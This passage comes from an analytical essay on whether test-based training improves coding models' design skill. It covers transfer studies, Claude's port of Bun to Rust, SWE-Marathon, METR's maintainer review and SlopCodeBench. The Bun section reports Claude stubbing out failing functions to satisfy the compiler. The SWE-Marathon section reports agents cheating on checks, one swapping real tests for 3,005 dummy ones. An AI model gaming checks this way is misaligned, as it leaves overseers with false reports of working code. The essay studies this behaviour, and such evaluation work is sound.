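| 800 | +4.15 | −1.33 |
| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 |

The other skills got slightly worse while the trained one improved, which fits the pessimistic hypothesis.

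However, the benchmark results from the controlled experiment suggest another explanation for part of the decline. Much of it came from finance questions, where the score fell from 52.0% to 44.7% after mathematics training, to 47.2% after code training, and to 41.4%, the largest drop, after general knowledge training. The legal score hardly changed in any of the three runs. Since the finance score also fell after training on unstructured questions, the decline can't be due only to structured skills failing to transfer. The training may have had side effects on such a small model, or the benchmark may be sensitive to something like answer format.

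Software design is also closer to programming than medicine is. Like law, it involves judgment and incomplete information, but it draws on much of the same knowledge as writing working code. Hu and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that gains will spread, but they don't measure whether getting better at passing tests improves design.

### Later evidence on transfer

Results from 2026 partly support this account, though the line between structured and unstructured tasks looks less sharp. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), training only on code gave the best coding score, 70.8 against 68.6 for training only on mathematics. The code-trained model did worse on a mathematics competition, at 79.2 against 83.1, and slightly worse on graduate-level science questions. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training in any of four domains improved mathematics, but logic and puzzle skills improved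 mainly with training on logic and puzzles. Those tasks are highly structured, so shared structure doesn't guarantee transfer.

The effect of training also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's score on a planning benchmark rose from 54.3 to 66.1, while Gemma's fell from 69.3 to 65.0. On a test of software tool use, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 22.7, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6.

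They also trained a version of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems, with a pass-rate reward for the code. Its score on contest programming rose from 21.0 to 30.2, compared with 23.6 after training on mathematics alone. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 66.2 to 56.7. Kimi, by contrast, seems to have become better at following specifications, perhaps because Surge's reward gave credit for each stated requirement, while a contest problem mostly rewards the right output.

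Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation for these mixed results. They sorted Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy, such as searching every case or simplifying the problem first. After mathematics training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies per question across 16 attempts, down from 3.24. In their account, training makes the model favor strategies that earned rewards, even on new tasks. This helps when those strategies suit the new task and hurts when it needs one the model now rarely tries. In the online shop example, the model would carry over to other tasks whichever habit was rewarded, whether careful checking or pasting code.

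Surge AI has also reported transfer in the other direction. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on long office tasks that included no software engineering. Its SWE-bench Pro score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, which they attribute to better habits in setting goals, keeping to them and checking results. This makes it more plausible that Kimi learned general working habits, although the evidence comes from the same company and the score was again based on tests.

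A study of conversation comes closer to measuring a quality that the reward leaves out. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts. Some runs used a verifier that checked final answers, and others used a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. Another model then judged the answers to open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The table gives those scores after 5, 10 and 15 passes through the training data, along with scores on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

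| Training | AlpacaEval | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 27.2 → 29.7 → 29.9 | 78.4 → 80.8 → 79.8 |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 27.6 → 31.2 → 35.1 | 76.4 → 77.2 → 77.6 |
| Conversation, reward model | 42.4 → 45.1 → 61.2 | 77.0 → 78.8 → 79.2 |

The original model scored only 4.3 on AlpacaEval, so training on mathematics appears to have improved conversation a lot before the gains leveled off. The leveling off may not be a limit, because the MATH500 score had also stopped rising, although accuracy on harder competition problems still rose from 13.1% to 16.0% between the last two measurements. When the training questions came from many subjects, conversation was still improving at the end of training.

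Some of the early improvement may have come from the model learning to finish its answers. On a similar benchmark, a quarter of the original model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on conversation with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

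## Rewriting Bun in Rust with its tests already written

Tests can guide a model during a job as well as during training. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large example, in which Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a widely used program, into the programming language Rust in 11 days.

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic and did much of the rewrite with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

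Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. It often leaked memory or crashed because a programmer had forgotten to release memory or had released it twice. Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it. The model's work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

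### From the old code to passing tests

The old program's test suite has 60,624 tests on Linux, which make about 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript and run on Bun, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in.

At the start, Sumner decided to translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would need temporary code to connect the Zig and the Rust. He also wanted the Rust to follow the Zig almost line for line, so that his team would recognize it, and left any redesign for later.

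He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Other instances of Claude traced how long each piece of data stays in use, because Rust requires this information. Sumner read the results and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each file, one instance wrote the Rust version, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the writer's reasoning. At the peak, about 64 instances worked in parallel and produced 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

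The next job was to get the code to compile. Sumner wanted the program split into about 100 separately compiled parts, and splitting it revealed some 16,000 compiler errors. Claude worked through those, then through crashes in Bun's basic commands, and finally through failing tests. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

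The process went wrong several times. Claude instances sharing a folder interfered with each other's work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he asked for every part to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. This was a form of reward hacking, since the stubs satisfied the compiler without implementing the functions. Claude also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that the stubs and the long comments both stopped within hours.

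### What the tests missed

The reviewers caught some bugs that the compiler couldn't. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection, then freed the connection's memory while the library was still using it.

Other bugs got past both the reviewers and the tests. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and his team had fixed them all. One came from a line that checked a condition and also updated a list of files. Zig runs such a line in every build, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users get, so the list stopped updating and a feature that reloads edited files broke for some projects.

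In another case, Claude had used 64 as a placeholder where the old code had 2,048, and the placeholder stayed in despite a comment marking it as temporary. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit.

According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics said that the developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that the developers skipped or deleted none, but they could still have edited some. Some edits would have been reasonable. One test required Bun to give an error on a file with 25,000 nested tables, and the test failed because the Rust version used less memory and could read the file.

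After the merge, Sumner's team added checks that don't depend on anyone writing a test for a particular case. They ran 11 rounds of automated security review and set up a program that feeds Bun's parsers unusual input around the clock. By July the program had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

### Why a port is a special case

When developers port a program, they can settle most questions about what the new version should do by checking the old one. For example, the Zig version ignored the last byte of certain text files if they had an odd number of bytes, while the Rust version crashed on them. The team restored the old behavior without working out what users would want.

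Most of the architecture carried over too. The main exception was the split into 100 parts, which required Claude to decide where to move code with circular dependencies. That takes some design judgment, although the compiler could at least confirm that the circular dependencies were gone.

The port therefore provides little evidence about whether Claude could have designed Bun. Like other results from commercial models, it can't be used to measure how much training on tests contributed. It shows that a model can do an enormous amount of work under supervision when a program can check most of the result.

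### What has happened to Bun since

Outside evidence supports the claim that the Rust version works. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun. Prisma, which makes database tools, ran a script that triggered a known memory leak. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds with the Zig version, but peaked at around 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds with the Rust version.

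There is less evidence about the quality of the code, and no independent reviewer appears to have published a systematic assessment of it. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust code, but Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, calls code quality the main problem with the original Bun. Kelley created Zig, so he isn't neutral either, but if he is right, a faithful translation will have preserved many of the flaws. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly. Sumner expects this share to fall as his team reworks the code.

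The stable release took much longer than the translation. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists a series of missed release dates, starting with July 7. The release came on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the program that Bun aims to replace. Because the release also added many features, the delay doesn't show how much repair the port needed.

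Proposed changes have piled up. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. Piirainen later found over 5,000 open pull requests in total. The backlog doesn't measure the code's quality, because Claude may be proposing fixes faster than the team can deal with them.

In *Bun v1.4.3*, published on October 10, Sumner (2026) announced 166 more fixes and a tool that finds type errors in TypeScript code. The tool is also a port of an existing program, and it passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests.

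### Similar jobs without a supervisor

The Bun port is a single success, reported by the person who ran it. SWE-Marathon, the benchmark on which Kimi improved after Surge's training, gives agents comparable jobs under fixed conditions. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each of the benchmark's 20 tasks would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours.

Eight tasks involve reproducing or extending existing software. In one, the agent rewrites Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, in Rust. The reference version has about 216,000 lines, and about 3,600 tests check the result. Five involve cloning products such as Slack and Excel, and the other seven cover machine learning and optimization. Agents get between 2 and 10 hours but aren't told the limit. Most tasks include some visible tests, but stricter hidden checks determine the score.

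For three of the product clones, a second agent also tries to use the finished application in a browser, and a judge scores it against a list of criteria. One Slack clone passed all the tests of its internal workings, but users couldn't get past the registration window.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, running each five times on every task. All of them solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Desai said in a talk that the best result at the time was 26%, and the public leaderboard has changed since. The original 13 didn't include Claude Fable 5, the model used for much of the Bun port.

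To find out why agents failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read failed attempts at ten of the tasks. It assigned a main cause to 526 of those attempts.

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The submitted code was wrong or incomplete | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
| The agent gave up or submitted too early | 7.6% |
| The agent tested its work inadequately | 4.0% |

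Desai and colleagues emphasize poor self-checking, because GPT-5.5 found some weakness in the agents' testing in 524 of the 526 failures. That count is less informative than it sounds, since a better test would have exposed the fault in almost any failed submission. Some examples are more convincing. One agent ran 34,212 checks on its program without a failure, but they didn't verify that the program rejected invalid input. Another stopped with 778 of 780 visible tests passing and got no credit.

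Across the whole benchmark, agents cheated in 132 of the 1,300 attempts by submitting something designed to fool the checks. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Kubernetes task requires at least 3,000 passing tests, so one agent emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132, though subtler cheating may have gone unnoticed.

Long jobs also caused some agents to get stuck repeating the same action, in one case 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% in the least repetitive attempts to 3.2% in the most repetitive.

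Sumner's setup avoided some of these difficulties. His agents could run the tests used to judge the port, and they had 11 days to get those tests to pass. When they took shortcuts, he changed their instructions. The difference in results therefore can't be attributed to the model alone.

### Size and checkability

Long tasks don't always need the most judgment, though people often treat them as if they do. The last task in this table comes from the online shop example.

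| Task | Size | What automatic checks can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Port Bun to Rust | 535,496 lines of old code | Most existing behavior |
| Reproduce a tool that helps people edit Java code | 68,186 responses to match | Whether each response matches the original tool's |
| Build a Slack clone | 143 tests and a browser trial | Whether messages arrive in order and survive a crash, but usability only through a judge |
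| Decide whether old product links should redirect | A few lines | Nothing until somebody decides what the shop wants |

If models succeed at longer and longer ports, they are getting better at sustaining work and correcting mistakes, but not necessarily at deciding what to build. Benchmarks could measure these abilities separately by varying how much the agent has to work out for itself while keeping the size of the task similar. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by asking models to build whole products and infer how they should behave. Desai and colleagues left all the product clones out of their failure analysis, so it can't show whether agents fail differently when more is left to their judgment.

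The Bun port involved both kinds of work. Tests could check most of the half-million translated lines, but not whether Sumner was right to keep the old structure. He could state that decision in a sentence, but if it was a mistake, his team will have more work each time they change the code.

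## Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

Neither Surge's experiment nor the Bun port included an independent code review. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, paid open-source maintainers to review smaller patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and decide whether they would merge them. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

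### How the reviews worked

METR recruited four maintainers from three Python projects. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models pass the tests at about the same rate on those 95 as on the full set. The original human fixes in the sample were small, averaging about 17 changed lines.

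The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI, another research organization, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, apparently 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. They worked on GitHub in private copies of the projects, restored to their state before the fix. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted a patch, or requested changes and gave their main reason.

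Some conditions favored the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to include proper ones. But the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, and only knew that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.

The main results assume that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This would understate the models' performance if the tests often failed good patches. Among the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks, the maintainers found a valid patch for only one task. METR didn't pick these patches at random, but correcting for an error rate of that size gave similar results.

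### The human baseline

Maintainers can disagree with each other about a patch or change their own minds. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 "golden patches", which were human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated the average golden patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor fixes.

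METR therefore treats 68% as full marks. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every golden patch passes the tests.

Dividing by the 68% baseline makes sense if maintainers reject about a third of good patches for reasons unrelated to quality. A model that wrote good patches for half the tasks would then have 34% accepted, and dividing by 68% would recover the true 50%. But the maintainers may have recognized some golden patches, since that code is in their projects today. If so, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

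A sample of 47 is also small. The true baseline could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. Over that range, the 34% in the example would adjust to between 62% and 42%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores, so objections to minor details can't explain most of the gap.

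### Why maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: poor code quality, damage to other code, or a failure of core functionality. Poor quality included verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards. A patch failed on core functionality if it had bugs or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests.

In the online shop, for example, a patch might remove the straight apostrophe from "Men's Shoes" but leave the curly one that word processors insert. If the tests contain only straight apostrophes, the patch passes, but a maintainer who knows where the product titles come from would reject it, mainly because it doesn't fully work rather than as a matter of taste. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, quotes METR as attributing "a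 meaningful chunk" of the rejections to failures of this kind.

The 24-point gap therefore has at least two sources. Some of it comes from wrong behavior that the tests miss but more thorough tests could catch. Some comes from qualities that don't affect behavior, which ordinary tests can't detect. Only the second source bears directly on whether training on tests improves design.

METR's *Research Update* had examined the same problem on a smaller scale in August 2025. METR researchers, rather than maintainers, judged patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two JavaScript and Python projects. The model passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches the researchers reviewed was ready to merge. They estimated that the passing patches still needed 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

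That earlier study also offers a rough check on whether better-written code passes the tests more often. The researchers found code quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, in 64% of the failing patches and 50% of the passing ones, and formatting problems in 73% and 75%, respectively. METR concluded that these faults weren't strongly related to passing. Only four of the patches had passed, though, and they came from different tasks, whereas training compares attempts at the same task.

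### Is the gap widening?

METR also compared how fast the two measures rose across five models released over about 15 months. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance, and the estimate changes a lot with the choice of data.

| Data | Average gap (standard error) | Widening per year (standard error) |
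|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn tasks | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest tasks | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
| All five models, no adjustment for the baseline | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |

The gap appears in every row, but the evidence that it is widening is much weaker. The "Leading models only" row leaves out GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark when it was released, and dropping that one model removes more than half of the widening. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores, so the gap narrowed. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so their rows may partly reflect one person's standards.

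Even if the 9.6 points are real, they don't show that passing patches got worse. Two rows of the table are enough to work out the underlying rates. If *p* is the yearly rise in test scores and *a* is the yearly rise in acceptance before the adjustment, then

p − a = 15.5 and p − a/0.68 = 9.6.

Solving these shows test scores rising by about 28 points a year and acceptance by 12.5, or 18 after the adjustment. So acceptance was rising quite fast on METR's fitted line.

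The same calculation on the average gaps gives an average test score of about 58% and an adjusted acceptance rate of about 33%, so maintainers would accept about 58% of the passing patches and reject the other 42%. If those shares had stayed the same for all five models, the gap would have widened as test scores rose, by 0.42 × 28, or about 12 points a year. The observed widening is slightly less than that, so a typical passing patch seems to have been about as acceptable at the end of the period as at the beginning, or perhaps slightly more so.

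### Progress from one model to the next

A straight line fitted to five models can hide a plateau at the end, so the next table lists the models in order of release. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calculated it once using the tests to judge success and once using the maintainers' decisions.

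| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they also found more that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 then passed the tests on nine more tasks, but its acceptance rate hardly rose, which is consistent with a ceiling on how much passing more tests improves acceptance. METR reports that Opus 4's progress consisted largely of turning patches that failed the tests into patches that maintainers rejected only for code quality.

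Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit that pattern. It passed the tests on only three more tasks than Claude Opus 4, and METR describes the improvement as mostly in code quality. GPT-5, released between the two, wrote much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models despite a similar test score. Code quality can evidently rise or fall without a matching change in test scores. The reason for Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement is unclear, since Anthropic may have rewarded code quality directly.

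The time horizons show how much the choice of standard matters, but they are weak evidence about the trend. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short and similar in length, so METR had to extrapolate. Its 95% interval for the difference in doubling time between the two standards is very wide, from −158 to 2 months.

### Did acceptance stop rising?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same acceptance rates. It argues that the rates had not improved since early 2025, and that models had therefore not become better at programming for over a year.

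The argument rests on fitting three trends to four of the five models and predicting the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. A constant rate over the whole period predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for METR's rising line.

The differences look smaller after taking square roots to express the errors in percentage points. The rising line was typically off by about 11 points and the constant by 10. The test also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage when there is so little data. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, for instance, the line is fitted to four models released within about seven months of each other, and it has to predict the result for a model released eight months before the earliest of them.

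There is also too little data to tell a plateau from steady progress. With about 95 tasks per model, each adjusted acceptance rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 9 points. At METR's average pace, acceptance would have risen by only about 11 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Data from five models can't establish whether this rise happened. Entropic Thoughts is right that the data contain no clear evidence of improvement after early 2025, but goes too far in treating this as evidence that improvement had stopped.

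Readers who discussed *Are LLMs not getting better?* online raised other objections. One pointed out that the sample blurs the trend by mixing companies' flagship models with cheaper ones, and that it ends just before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a big step forward. Another suspected that models improve in occasional jumps while harnesses improve steadily. METR used one harness throughout, so its study would miss any progress in harnesses.

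### First drafts and finished work

METR says its results don't establish a fundamental limit on what models can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore compared the agents' first drafts with golden patches that humans had already revised. It thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about style and project standards, since a model may be able to follow these standards once somebody points them out.

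A merge decision is an imperfect measure of quality too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of real pull requests meant to fix performance problems, reports that projects merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the humans'. Many of the humans merged their own work, so this gap is not clear evidence of a large difference in quality. Somebody other than the author merged 39% of the agents' fixes and 35% of the humans'. Once a reviewer had approved a fix, the project almost always merged it, whether an agent (95%) or a human (96%) had written it.

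Maintainers also accept patches that don't work as described. Of 30 merged fixes whose speed the researchers measured, 18 met their standard for a real improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with a merged fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. Maintainers are good judges of what they want in their own projects, but they can't tell how fast a patch will run just by reading it.

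### Reviews of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, though many people have shared impressions of newer models. Willison, who found the Rust files in Claude Code, wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point that opened up much harder coding problems. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, expects the gap to close. The Decoder reported his argument that capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall doesn't last long. That argument assumes that acceptance by maintainers improves as fast as those capabilities, and METR's data couldn't show whether it does.

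*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during code review into separate tests. In one example, a patch to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, could add the requested feature and still break compatibility. Many of the agents' patches passed the feature tests but failed the tests based on reviewers' requirements. Additional tests can therefore cover part of the gap between passing the feature tests and satisfying maintainers.

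The closest thing to a follow-up with 2026 models comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed what a patch would need before they would merge it. Tests check some of these criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability. A patch that misses any essential criterion scores zero, and the rest earn a weighted score. In June 2026, the best model on the 100 hardest tasks (the Main set) was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 34.3%.

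Scores have gone up since then. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% in July and Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in October. These figures use version 1.1 of the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with the June score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version gives zero to attempts in which the model looked up the solution online, a change that by itself should lower scores.

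Newer models probably do better by the maintainers' written criteria, but we can't tell from the scores whether the gap between passing tests and being mergeable has narrowed. Working code is one of the essential criteria, so a model can raise its score just by getting more patches to work. To measure the gap, Cognition would have to publish both how often each model's patches pass the functional tests and how often they meet all the essential criteria.

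Lu and colleagues give one example of working code that a maintainer would still refuse. The task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints to the standard error stream. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same stream. Users see the same text either way. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

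## Agents extending their own code in SlopCodeBench

The flaw in that patch causes no trouble until somebody changes `LOG_WARNING()`, and most benchmarks end before that happens. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed around later changes. An agent writes a program from scratch, then has to extend its own code as new requirements arrive.

### Five requests for one program

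In one of the 36 problems, the agent has to build a command-line tool that searches source code. The requirements arrive in five stages, which Orlanski and colleagues call checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or a pattern of characters |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Search by code structure, with placeholders such as `$X` that match any piece of code |
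| 4 | Select particular kinds of code and fix matches automatically |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java |

The first specification fixes what the user types and the exact format of the output, but lets the agent decide how to organize the program. A quick solution that treats each Python file as plain text would work at checkpoint 1, but searching by structure at checkpoint 3 requires the tool to parse the code, as a compiler would. Checkpoints 2 and 5 are fairly easy if the code for each language is in one place, but tedious if assumptions about Python are scattered through the program.

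The agent sees the specification and its examples, but never the tests or their results. It starts each checkpoint in a fresh session, with its old code but no record of why it wrote the code that way. In SlopCodeBench the agent has to build on a structure it designed itself, whereas in benchmarks based on the history of real projects it usually works within one that people designed.

### Measuring erosion and verbosity

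Agents often add a feature by inserting more branches into a function that already has many. Orlanski and colleagues call the result *structural erosion*. They measure it using cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of places where it branches. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's mass in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose an early version of the search tool has three functions.

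| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load_rules` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| `print_match` | 2 | 25 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| `find_matches` | 15 | 36 | 15 × 6 = 90 |

Only `find_matches` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 90/120 = 0.75. If the agent split that function into two with a complexity of 8 each, erosion would drop to zero, although the program would still contain the same branches. The split might make the code easier to read, but the drop from 0.75 to 0 would exaggerate the improvement.

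*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. The online shop's pasted copies would count as duplicates. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern and 30 are duplicates, with 10 lines counted in both groups, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10)/200 = 0.35. Neither measure depends on whether the program works.

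### How one early mistake affects later scores

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on all 196 checkpoints, and none completed any problem. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict solve rate, at 14.8% (29 checkpoints).

A strict solve requires the program to pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. For example, the search tool is supposed to skip files it can't decode. If it crashes on them instead, it fails checkpoint 1, and unless the agent fixes the bug, it also fails the other four, however good the new code is. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting each checkpoint's new features right but never repaired an old mistake, it would strictly solve 80% of first checkpoints and only about 33% (0.8⁵) of fifth ones, even if its code never became harder to extend.

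Two less strict scores reduce this effect. The isolated score leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints, and the core score counts only behavior that the specification states or shows. GPT 5.5 solved 28.1% of checkpoints by the isolated score and 66.8% by the core score.

Across all the models, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Failures on old tests can't explain that decline, but harder requirements might. Orlanski and colleagues don't report an experiment in which agents start the later checkpoints from well-designed code, which would show how much of the decline comes from the agents' own earlier code.

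The quality measures got worse in most attempts, with erosion rising in 77% of them and verbosity in 75.5%. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a resource manager whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and the function's complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the command's options with a standard Python library, but the last used handwritten code with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

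### Comparison with human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects written by people. Average erosion was 0.34, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19, compared with 0.44. Popularity made little difference, with erosion averaging 0.33 in hobby projects and 0.37 in the best-known ones.

These gaps are large, but some of the verbosity gap may come from the choice of patterns. Orlanski and colleagues based them partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write and on complaints from social media, so the patterns may miss bad habits that are more common among people. High scores don't always indicate carelessness. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, mostly because it keeps a separate file for each kind of model. The erosion score of scikit-learn, whose maintainers reviewed patches for METR,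 is 0.41.

Orlanski and colleagues also sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history. Erosion grew about five times as fast between checkpoints in agents' code as between sampled commits in the typical human project, and verbosity grew six to seven times as fast. This comparison is rough because two sampled commits can be days or years apart, while each checkpoint adds a batch of features to a small program. The share of projects that got worse is easier to interpret. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects that had enough history to measure, compared with 77% for agents. The gap was smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of the human projects, compared with 75.5% for agents.

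### Large differences between models

Some models wrote much better-structured code than others with similar test scores. The table combines results from the paper with newer ones from *SlopCode Bench*, a results page run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Strict (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
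|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | high | 9.7 | 56.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | high | 11.2 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | high | 10.7 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | high | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | extra high | 14.3 | 70.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8 | 66.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 16.3 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 9.2 | 57.7 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
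| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 9.7 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
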